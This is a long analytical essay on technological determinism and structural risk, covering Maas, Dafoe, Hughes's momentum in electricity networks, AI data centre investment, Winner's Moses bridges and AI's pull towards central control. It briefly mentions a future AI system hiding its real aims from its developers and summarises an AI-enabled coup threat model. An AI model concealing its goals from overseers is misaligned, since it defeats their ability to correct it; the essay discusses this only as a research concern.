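The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many lasting exceptions, more than we would expect if competition pushed every society along the same path. *No True Scotland*, on his Substack criticalmaas, describes Cahokia, a powerful and hierarchical society in North America that had no writing, and the stick charts that Pacific islanders made for navigation. He argues that such cases show technology can take more paths, and a wider range of them, than people tend to assume.

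Determinists can reply that the differences were trivial, reflected local materials, or led nowhere. Maas is more interested in the reply that premodern societies do not count because they were not truly technological. Heilbroner made a version of this reply when he argued that technical change followed a clearer path under capitalism than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that nobody has found a good way to distinguish technological societies from earlier ones. Historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, for example, so they cannot say which earlier technologies were necessary for it.

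He also doubts that survival is a reliable guide. States with writing and bureaucracies sometimes fell to enemies who had neither, as in the collapse of the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean. Others became vulnerable because their supply chains were complex. Stone buildings outlast wooden ones, which burn down, so the record favours certain kinds of society. A scholar who looks for what the survivors had in common will tend to find a single path.

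This is a fair warning about long-run patterns, but it is only partly an objection to Dafoe's theory. The theory allows for variety where competition is weak, so a counterexample would have to involve a useful technology and a dangerous rival. Cahokia had no neighbour that used writing to defeat it. The fallen Bronze Age states are closer to a counterexample, since they suggest that the more elaborate technology does not always win. Dafoe could reply that whatever wins is better adapted, but that would make the theory true by definition.

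Modern weapons are a harder test. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), also by Maas, lists technologies that states delayed or abandoned, many of them during the Cold War. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. In a comment on a related online discussion, Maas said he had collected about 160 candidate cases, but that many needed much more investigation.

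A government's reasons for dropping a weapon matter. If the weapon is expensive and adds little to what the government already has, a theory of competition would predict the decision. Teller's bomb may be an example, since no target required it. Maas says that other decisions reflected cost, infighting or political instability, and that a few reflected real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. The nuclear programmes are his best evidence, since nuclear weapons are clearly useful to a threatened state. However, some of the countries that gave them up had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which reduced the pressure to have their own.

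Maas's 2022 list of cases of restraint also includes a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban", as evidence that restraint can last for centuries. Dafoe used the same doubtful story to show that restraint ends when a stronger power arrives. The Tokugawa records support a more modest claim, that a society can keep a weapon in common use and still largely prevent people from turning it on one another. This required a central government that could punish offenders and villagers willing to watch one another.

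### Agency and artificial general intelligence

By the 2025 interview, Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Critics of such companies object that calling AGI inevitable takes away citizens' power to imagine alternatives. Dotson (2015), writing about the Silicon Valley slogan "permissionless innovation", treats the antidemocratic slant of determinism as well recognised. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will spend their effort where the system cancels it out.

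That is reasonable advice if the picture is accurate. But a company in a race has an interest in believing that the race would go on without it, and could use the theory as an excuse. Dafoe's career suggests a less fatalistic reading. He said he had joined DeepMind partly because the ideas and character of a few people matter greatly at pivotal moments, and he wanted to advise the people who might be involved. This fits the theory only if such moments are exceptions to the long-run pattern, or if those people can change the competition itself.

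He was more doubtful about differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. His example of what it could achieve is the seatbelt, which someone could in principle have invented before the car. The strategy requires finding two workable technical paths, predicting where each will lead, and pushing for one that others are not already pursuing, all of which is hard. Anyone who knows which technology will work next can build a business on it, so companies are probably already looking for it.

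Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, shows the difficulty. Researchers worried about AGI safety helped to develop it, and it became important to commercial chatbots. Dafoe suggested that without these researchers, the method might have come two years later, once companies found that they could not sell an assistant that ignored instructions. If so, their work affected when the method arrived more than the direction AI took. He still considered safety research a very good bet overall, but thought its supporters should look for problems that the market will not solve in time, such as a future system that hides its real aims from its developers.

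Maas expects restraint to be difficult with AI as well, partly because developers can profit from AI at every stage. Dafoe placed more hope in cooperation, and said that countries able to coordinate globally could deploy AI only as far as was safe. This follows from his theory, in which competition removes the choice. The Tokugawa managed something similar among the domains of Japan, where a lord had little to fear from a neighbour with better guns. Their peace did not bind the United States, and an agreement on AI would have the same weakness if it left out a country capable of building the most powerful systems.

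## Electric power networks and technological momentum

Besides Japan, Dafoe used Britain's electricity supply as a historical example of competition overriding what a society preferred. For decades Britain made its electricity in small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, but then it built a national grid. Dafoe took the case from the American historian Thomas Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* (1983) traced the spread of electricity in the United States, Germany and Britain between 1880 and 1930. Hughes drew a different lesson, that people can shape a technology fairly freely while it is new, but that a large system becomes harder to redirect as money, skills and interests gather around it. He called this technological momentum.

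### How a large system grows

Hughes studied whole systems, because a light bulb is no use without a generator and cables, and a company that sells light also needs lenders, trained engineers and legal permission to dig up the street. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, summarise the phases through which he thought such systems pass:

- **Invention and development.** An inventor or entrepreneur works up a new product and finds engineers and financiers for it.
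- **Technology transfer.** The technology spreads to other regions and countries.
- **Growth.** The system serves more people, and its parts become more specialised.
- **Momentum.** Earlier decisions and investments begin to rule out alternatives.
- **Style.** Geography, law and culture give the system a different character in each place.

The phases overlap, and Hughes did not think that systems always went through them in a straight line.

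Technical systems grow unevenly, and Hughes called a component that holds back the rest a "reverse salient", after the military term for a stretch of front line that lags behind the advance on either side. Hughes (1991) gave the example of the ship's compass in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and both disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns were also gaining range, which magnified the effect of a faulty reading. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on the problem, funded by an arms race, and by the eve of the First World War they had a gyrocompass that did not depend on magnetism.

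Distance was an early reverse salient in electric power. Thomas Edison's low-voltage direct current could serve only customers near the generating station at a reasonable cost. The industry eventually adopted alternating current, which avoided this problem because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) treats the contest as evidence that the choice was open, since direct current might have won with suitable breakthroughs. That is hard to establish, because the transformer gave alternating current a real advantage at the time. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people probably overstate how often early choices fix later ones, and that the technology that won often had better costs and benefits anyway.

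Momentum can build up whether or not the original choice was a good one. By the time a system is mature, manufacturers make its special parts, engineers have trained on it and banks have lent against it, so they all stand to lose if it changes. The owners of an old power station have also already paid to build it, so they only need to cover fuel, wages and repairs, while a replacement must also earn back its construction cost. The old station can therefore stay in business for years after engineers know how to build a better one.

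Hughes returned to the idea in a chapter for the 1994 collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, where he placed it between technological determinism and social constructivism. He argued that constructivism describes young systems well but determinism describes mature ones better. Still, he thought even a mature system could be controlled. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he rejected the picture of technology as a juggernaut that drags society behind it, citing Victorian England, where nervous small-town councils delayed electrification for years.

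### Chicago, Berlin and London

In the early twentieth century, engineers in Chicago, Berlin and London could buy much the same equipment but built very different networks. Hughes gave each city a chapter, and the chapter titles indicate how he explained the differences.

| City | Power supply | Main customers | Hughes's chapter title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | One system with several large stations | Households, transport and other users on a mass scale | The Dominance of Technology |
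| Berlin | A few large stations | Industry and transport | The Coordination of Technology and Politics |
| London | 65 utilities with about 70 stations | Hotels, public buildings and wealthy households | The Primacy of Politics |

London's stations had an average capacity of just over 5,000 kilowatts. Hughes also counted 49 types of supply system, 10 frequencies, 32 voltages for transmission and 24 for distribution. A Londoner could have one kind of electricity at home, another at the office and a third in the street lamps between them. The number of stations is uncertain. Hughes gives 75 later in the same essay, while Burne's *The Electric Power Stations of London*, an engineer's account from the period, gives "some forty". The counts may cover different years or use different boundaries for the city, but on any of these figures London's supply was far more divided than Chicago's.

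This division made electricity expensive. A utility needs enough machinery for its busiest hour, and much of that machinery stands idle for the rest of the day. The average share of capacity in use is called the load factor. A large network can raise it by combining customers who want power at different times, such as factories during the day and homes in the evening. London's small utilities could do less of this, so their load factors were low and their costs were high.

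Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago utility, understood that most of his costs came from equipment, and cut prices to keep it in use. According to *American Genesis*, Hughes's later history of American technology, Insull liked to show charts comparing London, which had high prices, wide profit margins and low output, with Chicago, which had the reverse.

Hughes traced the difference to laws that Parliament had passed since 1882, not to British engineering. British physics was excellent, the newer universities taught electrical engineering as well as their foreign counterparts, and London's stations were small but well designed. The laws tied electricity supply to the areas of local authorities, because a council could not regulate or buy a system that extended beyond its boundaries. The Institution of Electrical Engineers complained that "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical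 origin" were limiting the growth of networks.

The laws cannot be the whole explanation, since north-east England was governed by the same Parliament and still developed one of the leading integrated networks of the period. Hughes, in *Managing Change*, describes the network's consulting engineer, Charles Merz, and another consulting engineer as entrepreneurs who treated finance and political power as means of bringing a technology into use. The comparison suggests that national law made a large network difficult to build, and that the result then depended on local politics and on who was trying to build it.

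Dafoe summarised Hughes as saying that local supply suited the British idea of democracy because it kept electricity under local control. This is partly right, but London's councils were protecting their authority over a service that utilities sold as a luxury. Chicago had less local control and much cheaper electricity. Which system was more democratic depends on whether control or access matters more.

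### When Britain built its grid

Dafoe has given two dates for the end of local supply. In his 2015 paper he put the change at the First World War, but in the 2025 interview he said the old system lasted until the Second, when its costs became excessive. *Networks of Power* cannot support the later date, because it stops at 1930.

The record mostly supports the earlier one, although Britain took some time to act. According to *The UK generation, transmission and distribution system*, about 600 independent power stations were in use by the First World War. Heavy demand from war industries exposed the weakness of this arrangement, and several committees investigated. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* notes that an act of 1919 encouraged public and private suppliers to connect their systems but had little effect.

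The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 was the decisive step. It set up a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid. The plan was to connect 126 of the largest and most efficient stations by high-voltage lines, standardise the frequency at 50 hertz, and close the other stations. Engineers had largely finished the grid by 1933.

The 1926 decision fits Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition only loosely. The war revealed the problem, but Britain won with its 600 stations and didn't pass the act until eight years after the armistice. Economic pressure probably mattered more. Understanding Society reports that poor supply impeded London's industrial development while Chicago's output grew rapidly. If this is right, Britain's preference held back its industry year after year, and the country could have kept to it for some time longer.

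Momentum better explains the delay. People at the time already knew what the alternative would look like. While the local stations were still running, *Engineering Wonders of the World* forecast that huge plants far from London, on cheap land with access to fuel and water, would eventually supply the city. It also predicted that the existing stations would only distribute their power. But each of those stations had an owner, staff and customers, and many of the owners were elected councils.

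Local stations remained after Parliament decided against them. The district council at Barnes, just outside the county of London, opened its own station in 1901. The station reached its maximum capacity in the late 1920s, at about the time of the act, and closed only in 1959, after several years on standby.

### Acting early or acting late

Hughes's account implies that governments should act while a system is young, but they may not yet know what to do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

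*Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, finds both halves of the problem in the history of Western regulation. Governments usually intervened after the large systems had grown up, partly because nobody in office could foresee the results of private decisions. In one of the essay's examples, Americans built remote suburbs around cars and dismantled much of their public transport, so returning to buses and trolleys is no longer practical in most cities. The essay recommends that developing countries, such as China, study these mistakes before committing to a technology. This is sensible advice for a country adopting an established technology, but the first country to adopt a new one has no earlier mistakes with it to study.

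Regulating early can also cause problems, as British electricity shows. In 1882 power stations were small and served their own neighbourhoods, so Parliament reasonably regulated them through local authorities. Engineers then learned to send power over long distances, and the law became an obstacle. Councils had meanwhile acquired powers and property that they wanted to keep. Early rules can build up momentum of their own, which is a reason to make them easy to revise.

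A more basic objection to the concept is that Hughes gave no measure of momentum, so historians usually infer it from the outcome. A system that resists change is said to have had a lot of momentum, and one that changes is said to have had little or to have met a large shock. London's electricity supply could therefore illustrate strong momentum up to 1926 and weak momentum afterwards. In DEMAND's *Networks of Power*, an academic reading group asked whether systems really have a momentum of their own, from which "events" then deflect them. It also asked whether anyone could identify today's reverse salients while engineers were still working on them.

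Hughes thought that only something as large as a war could break momentum. Sovacool and colleagues cite Richard Hirsh, who found that regulation and social movements can also break it when they coincide with technical change. They think that theories like Hughes's overemphasise successful systems and pay too little attention to conflict and failure, and they add later phases in which a system reorganises, loses control of its direction or declines. Electric streetcars in the United States and coal in Britain both declined after long dominance. These additions make the theory more accurate but do not help predict when a system will decline.

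The concept can still be useful if people estimate momentum in advance. They could ask how much a system's owners would lose by stopping today, and how much longer their contracts and equipment will last. Dafoe similarly told 80,000 Hours that when a society begins to invest heavily in new infrastructure, it should ask whether the spending will make it harder to choose a different path later.

### AI data centres

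Companies are now making investments of this kind in data centres, the buildings full of computer chips on which they train and run AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, these four companies planned to increase their combined capital spending by 77 per cent, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. Amazon had since raised its own plan to $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (July 2026). The totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

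Only the money the companies have already spent is a sunk cost. They can still cancel much of their planned spending, although contracts make this harder. In 2024, for example, Constellation Energy announced that Microsoft would buy power for 20 years from a reactor it planned to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An agreement that long will outlast several generations of AI models, and it gives the power company and its lenders an interest in continued demand for computing.

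Insull's reasoning about load factors also applies to data centres. Once a company has paid for one, it gains from any customer who covers the running costs, so it has a reason to cut prices and look for new uses until the machines are busy. If it pauses training for safety reasons, it must still pay for the building. This is a structural pressure in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a cautious new chief executive would face the same bills.

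The comparison with power stations is weaker in other ways. The Barnes station ran for decades, whereas AI companies replace their chips every few years and can spend less or buy something different each time. Data centres are also fairly flexible, since the same chips can run a chatbot, a scientific model or a safety test. The spending therefore commits companies more firmly to large-scale computing than to any particular kind of AI.

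A data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid, which gives public authorities some control over the system's growth. A pause on approving new connections in a state such as Texas tests how far authorities can still redirect the system. Existing data centres keep running, but new ones cannot draw on the grid, so electricity becomes the reverse salient. Hughes would expect engineers and managers to concentrate on getting round it, perhaps by generating their own power, using more efficient chips or moving to another state. If total construction hardly slows, the pause will have changed only where companies build and how they get their power. If companies cancel projects without replacing them elsewhere, the system is still young enough for a single state to influence.

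## The Long Island parkway bridges and the politics of artifacts

Like Hughes, the American political theorist Langdon Winner thought that people have the most freedom to shape a technology while it is new. He concluded that if early design choices settle how people live and work for decades, they resemble laws, and citizens should examine them just as carefully. He made this case in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980), an essay that readers mostly remember for a few paragraphs about low bridges on Long Island, near New York City.

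Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He was replying to scholars who thought only the social system around a technology matters. He agreed that social forces shape machines, but thought these scholars paid too little attention to the machines themselves.

The essay makes two claims. The first is that the design of a device can settle a dispute in a community, when another design might have settled it differently. The second is that some technologies require or favour a particular form of authority, however people design them. The bridges bear only on the first claim.

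### The bridges and the moulding machines

Robert Moses never held elected office, but he built many of New York's roads, bridges and parks between the 1920s and the 1960s. His parkways, landscaped roads for cars, took people across Long Island towards Jones Beach, a state park that opened in 1929. Winner wrote that Moses had about 200 overpasses built too low for buses. Some left only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and a bus was twelve feet tall. Poor and black New Yorkers mostly travelled by public transport, so the bridges would keep them away but let white families with cars through. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner took all this from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

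His other example of deliberate design was Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, McCormick spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. He had wanted them to break the union of skilled moulders, and by then they had.

### Testing the bridge story

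Caro learned of Moses's motive from Sidney Shapiro, a close associate and former chief engineer of the Long Island State Park Commission. According to Fox News, Shapiro died two years before the book came out, so later researchers could not question him about it. Caro also interviewed Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed how low the bridges looked and measured one with a yardstick, finding it eleven feet high at the kerb. Koppelman concluded that Moses had meant to keep buses out, but the bridge's height alone could not establish that intent.

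In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges doubted the story. He pointed out that American parkways generally excluded buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles. The practice went back to nineteenth-century carriage drives, and the only exception he knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could therefore hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Long Island also had a railway and ordinary roads, so people without cars had other ways to reach the coast. American engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost a great deal and served little purpose.

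The ban on buses is an innocent explanation for the low bridges, but it does not rule out Caro's. A legislature can repeal a ban quickly, whereas replacing 200 bridges would take years, so an official who wanted to keep buses out permanently still had a reason to build low bridges. The authorities could also exclude people without low bridges. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes Caro's report that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that black groups who chartered buses found permits very hard to get.

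Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges in the same issue and printed a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. Berry (2015), writing to a mailing list for historians of computing, quotes their remark that they had considered publishing the timetable alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". They still considered the matter open. They called the story an urban legend that changes with each telling, and doubted that anyone could establish what Moses had intended.

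Joerges (1999) replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that he had not set out to prove Winner wrong about Moses, and that his own version was open to dispute too. He objected more to the general theory, which he thought doubtful for any artifact.

Nobody has found a document that settles Moses's motive, but the bridges' clearances can be measured. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, measured them for *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (Campanella, 2017), where he wrote that he had always doubted the story, though not Moses's bigotry. According to *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (Brasuell, 2021), Campanella compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that clearances were substantially lower on the Southern State.

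Parkways outside Long Island also had low bridges. Route Fifty's *New York State ‘Bridge Strikes’ Prompt New Detection Systems* (2015) gives typical clearances of 8 to 11 feet for the stone arches on parkways in the lower Hudson Valley. Campanella's result is still a problem for Joerges, because a general ban on buses cannot explain why one parkway had lower bridges than others with the same ban. Braverman concludes from this result in a blog post, *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017), that Caro was probably right. In an opinion piece, *Buttigieg’s ‘Systemic Racism’ Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, the historian Vincent Cannato accepts the difference in height but denies that it proves a racial motive. He seems to be right about this, since a tighter budget could also produce lower bridges.

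Kenneth Jackson, a leading historian of New York, told the Washington Post in 2021 that Caro was wrong and that the bridges were low because of cost. The newspaper was checking the story because the US transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, had repeated it at a press conference. Jackson cited Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who had given the same explanation. He also pointed to the North Shore Bus Company's schedule for the summer of 1937, which listed several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

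The schedule shows that the bridges did not close the beach to people without cars, but not whether Moses hoped they would. The evidence on his intent is largely conflicting accounts from two colleagues. The cost of the trip may have kept more people away than the bridges did. In a 1951 report that Joerges quotes, Moses told the mayor that a one-way fare of 80 cents was driving low-income families to Coney Island instead. Cannato adds that less than 5 per cent of the city's residents were black in 1930, so most of the people low bridges could have excluded at first were working-class whites.

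Moses was a bigot, his bridges were unusually low, and buses could not use his parkways. But buses reached the beach by other roads, and the claim that he lowered the bridges to keep out poor and black visitors rests mainly on Shapiro's word.

### Does Winner need the story?

Winner needed only one sound example to show that a design can settle a dispute, and McCormick's moulding machines are a better example than the bridges. McCormick described the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", and their poor castings make it hard to argue that his aim was efficiency. An instrumentalist could reply that he used a machine as a weapon, as a robber uses a gun. Winner would answer that the machines weakened the union by making its members' skills unnecessary, so the politics lay in the choice of equipment and not in anything workers later made with it.

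Losing the bridge example would weaken Winner's thesis more if Joerges were right about artifacts in general. Joerges locates their power in the rules about who may use them, and thinks the physical form of a building rarely matters except in trivial ways. This fits a parkway closed to buses by law, but it does not fit stairs. A wheelchair user may have the right to enter a public building and still be unable to get in. Winner used this example himself and noted that such barriers came mostly from long neglect, not from any wish to exclude disabled people, so it supports his thesis without any need to establish an official's motives.

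### The tomato harvester

The mechanical tomato harvester had much larger effects than the moulding machines, and again Winner knew of nobody who had planned the harm. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. It cut the plants, shook off the fruit and, in later models, sorted the tomatoes electronically. Crews of pickers had gone through a field three or four times, but the machine needed only one pass. Plant breeders developed tougher tomatoes to survive the handling, but they tasted somewhat worse.

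The harvester saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could justify buying one. Winner reports that California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although production rose substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

The machine was probably not the only cause of these changes. At the end of 1964, the United States closed the programme that had brought Mexican labourers to its farms, which gave growers another reason to mechanise. But the machine's price helps explain why the gains went mainly to large farms.

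William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the inventors of the harvester and the hard tomato did not want to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed a longer pattern in which public agricultural research tended to serve large agribusinesses. He compared it to a deck stacked long before the game began.

This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by structural risk. A grower who kept hiring pickers out of loyalty would have paid more per ton than competitors who did not. That decision would have saved a few jobs for a while but made little difference to the industry.

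The university and the state had more power than any grower. They could have paid for research into machines for small farms, or helped the workers who lost their jobs. California Rural Legal Assistance sued the university on behalf of farmworkers and others, arguing that it was spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that accepting this argument would mean giving up all research with any practical potential. This reply overstates the problem, because a public body can consider who is likely to benefit from a project without requiring that everyone benefit equally.

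The bridges, as Caro described them, are a poor model for structural risk. One powerful man wanted to keep people out, and a different official might have let them in, so in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms this would be misuse. If Joerges and Jackson are right, however, the bridges are a structural case, because custom and cost produced a barrier to buses that nobody intended.

Winner's account also draws attention to technologies that move wealth and power from one group to another while working exactly as their buyers hoped. Writing on structural risk can easily miss these if it looks only for races that every competitor would like to stop. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario about nuclear deterrence, both governments could end up in a war that neither wanted, whereas the people who gained from the harvester had little reason to regret the outcome.

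### When a technology needs a form of authority

In all these cases, a different design or policy could have led to a different result. Winner's other claim concerns technologies that he thought left no such room, which he called inherently political. It comes in two versions:

- **The strong version** says that a technology requires certain social arrangements in order to work, much as a car requires wheels. Winner meant practical necessity, not logical necessity.
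- **The weak version** says that a technology is strongly compatible with certain arrangements but could work under others.

The atomic bomb was his clearest example of the strong version. It is so destructive that any state that has one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, needs a strict chain of command. Friedrich Engels had made a similar argument about cotton mills, railways and ships in 1872. Workers in a mill had to keep pace with the steam engine, and Engels thought they would still need to obey someone after a revolution removed the capitalists.

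Solar energy illustrates the weak version. Its supporters in the 1970s said it suited a democratic society, because communities could build and manage small systems, but they did not say it required democracy. Winner was sceptical even of this weaker claim, and expected the political effects to depend on the equipment and institutions people chose.

He also separated the authority a technology needs internally from its effects on the rest of society. A democracy can have a strict chain of command for its bombs and still hold free elections. He feared that the authority nuclear power needed would spread into the rest of society. If reactors ran on recycled plutonium, terrorists might steal some, and governments would have a reason to vet workers, tap telephones and plant informers. He cited the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who expected the case for restricting civil liberties to become compelling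 once the risk of theft was real.

France has used recycled plutonium in its power reactors for decades and has remained a democracy. Secrecy and armed guards surround the material, so the industry does need strict internal authority, but the broad loss of liberty that Ayres feared has not followed. He might answer that his prediction has not been fully tested, because nobody has yet stolen enough plutonium in France.

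### Does frontier AI favour central control?

The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, seem to favour large organisations at least as much as railways did. Only a handful of companies can afford the biggest data centres, which supports the weak version of Winner's claim, but the cost does not determine who must own or govern the models. A public laboratory or an international consortium could run the same machines, though it would probably still need central management.

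One argument for stronger control starts, like Ayres's, from the danger of theft. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the weights has the model. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. They want governments to track the chips and help protect the weights to keep dangerous systems from terrorists. If a model could give a small group the means to kill millions, a government would have strong reasons to vet the developer's staff and monitor large computing facilities.

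Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think limits on who may have powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few providers whose failures could affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences against attacks, for instance by using AI to find and repair weaknesses in software. Their proposal seems better suited to cyberattacks than to engineered diseases, because a software company can distribute a repair in hours, whereas a new vaccine takes months.

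Open-weight models are the clearest evidence against the strong version. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to a leading OpenAI model on several tests, and let anyone download its weights. Someone with suitable hardware can run such a model without permission from DeepSeek or a government. Thousands of people do so every day without causing an emergency, whereas a nuclear weapon outside any chain of command would be one.

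That does not make open-weight models democratic in the way that solar enthusiasts hoped their panels would be. Users can adapt a model, but they still depend on a company to train the next one, and the company can decide not to release it. Openness could also lead to more state control. Nobody can recall a file once people around the world have copied it, so a government that came to see a model as dangerous would have to watch the model's users or restrict what they could buy, such as laboratory supplies. Ayres feared that a government would search the whole country to recover stolen plutonium, but a government searching for copies of a model could not be sure it had found them all.

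AI may also favour central power for a reason that Engels and Winner did not consider. In their examples, the people in charge need many others to obey, and a crew or workforce that can refuse has some influence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs. Current systems are not reliable enough to replace them. If later systems are, a small group with a large enough lead in AI over its opponents could hold power against the wishes of almost everyone else, even without a monopoly on the technology.

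Together, these arguments count against the idea that AI as such requires central control, but they give fairly good reason to think that frontier development favours it and that fear of particular capabilities could push governments further towards it. How far governments go will depend on what the models can do and on whether defences improve first, and Winner's theory cannot predict either.

Whoever controls a model can also change it after release. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that Moses's bridges could exclude people consistently only because they were stable and lasting. Social media feed algorithms adjust continually to new data and users' behaviour, so Longo and Coeckelbergh think these algorithms have politics in a different and less settled way. They accept that platforms also have durable features, such as moderation policies.

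The contrast fits chatbots less well, since developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it or change its rules for every customer overnight, which Moses could not have done with 200 bridges. A downloaded model is more like a bridge, because the company that made it cannot alter the copies people already have.

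## Fetal ultrasound and ranked social media feeds

A bridge too low for buses physically stops them, but technologies that matter for structural risk usually leave people a choice. AI that tracked submarines would still leave a rival government free to wait, and social media users can scroll past whatever a feed shows them. Anyone who claims that such a technology changes what many people do must therefore explain the mechanism by which its design affects conduct when people could still act differently. Theories of technological mediation explain this through what people perceive and feel responsible for, while theories of affordance explain it through which actions an object makes easy or hard.

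### Ihde's four relations

The American philosopher Don Ihde observed that people encounter much of the world through devices, and he asked what position a device occupies in their experience. He distinguished four relations, which Salas-Guerra (2026), in *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts*, summarises:

- **Embodiment.** A person perceives the world through the device and stops noticing it, as with glasses or a cane.
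- **Hermeneutic.** A person reads the device to learn about something else, as with a thermometer. The word comes from the study of interpretation.
- **Alterity.** A person deals with the device as if it were someone else, as people may do with a robot or an AI agent.
- **Background.** The device shapes the surroundings without attracting attention, like the lighting in an office.

These relations describe ways of using a device, so one device can appear in several of them. Talking on a phone is close to an embodiment relation, while checking the weather on it is a hermeneutic one.

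### Ultrasound and the duty to decide

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended Ihde's approach to moral decisions. His main example, in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008), was the pair of routine scans that Dutch clinics then offered to pregnant women. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and helped estimate the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of a fold at the back of the fetus's neck. The second, at 20 weeks, checked the whole body for defects.

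An ultrasound scan involves a hermeneutic relation, because the machine turns reflected sound into a picture that someone has to interpret. At 11 weeks a fetus weighs about 30 grams, but on the screen it can look as large as a newborn, and it appears apart from its mother's body. Verbeek argued that such images encourage people to see the fetus as a separate person, while the measurements present it as a patient with a calculable risk of disease.

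Verbeek thinks the scan's most important effect is to make parents responsible for a decision. Without a test, a congenital condition happens to a family. Once clinics offer everyone a test, declining it is also a choice, and other people may think it irresponsible. The first scan gave only a probability. To be certain, a woman needed amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb. Verbeek put the risk of the procedure causing a miscarriage at about 1 in 250, which for many couples was higher than the risk that the child had Down's syndrome.

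In Verbeek's account, ultrasound may lead to an abortion by revealing a defect, or make one less likely by strengthening the parents' attachment to the child they have seen. He did not claim that it determines what parents decide, so his theory predicts that they will face a decision but not what most of them will choose. His evidence on the overall result is thin. He cites a 2006 newspaper report that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects, such as a harelip.

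The scanner is also only part of the explanation. Clinics chose 20 weeks partly because Dutch law allowed abortion until the 24th week, and they could have used the same machine only to date pregnancies. Dutch clinics have since replaced the neck measurement with a blood test that examines fetal DNA, which means far fewer women need amniocentesis. Parents still have to decide whether to be tested, but testing now poses less risk to a healthy pregnancy.

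Verbeek concluded that moral agency is distributed over people and artifacts. One can accept his account of the parents without accepting this conclusion, since a scanner can create a responsibility without bearing any of it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021) gives a milder version, in which technology is never neutral but designers and users have some influence over its moral significance. This view is close to what Feenberg called critical theory.

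The French sociologist Bruno Latour described a more forceful kind of mediation. A university that wants drivers to slow down on campus can put up a sign, post a police officer or build a speed bump. Latour called the speed bump an example of delegation, because engineers have handed the officer's task to a piece of concrete. Drivers who would have ignored the sign now slow down, but to protect their suspension rather than for the university's reasons. The bump slows ambulances too. Unlike ultrasound, which gives parents a new decision to make, the speed bump leaves drivers with little choice.

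### Affordances

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal. A firm, flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a baby. The affordance depends on both the object and the body, and it exists whether or not anyone notices it.

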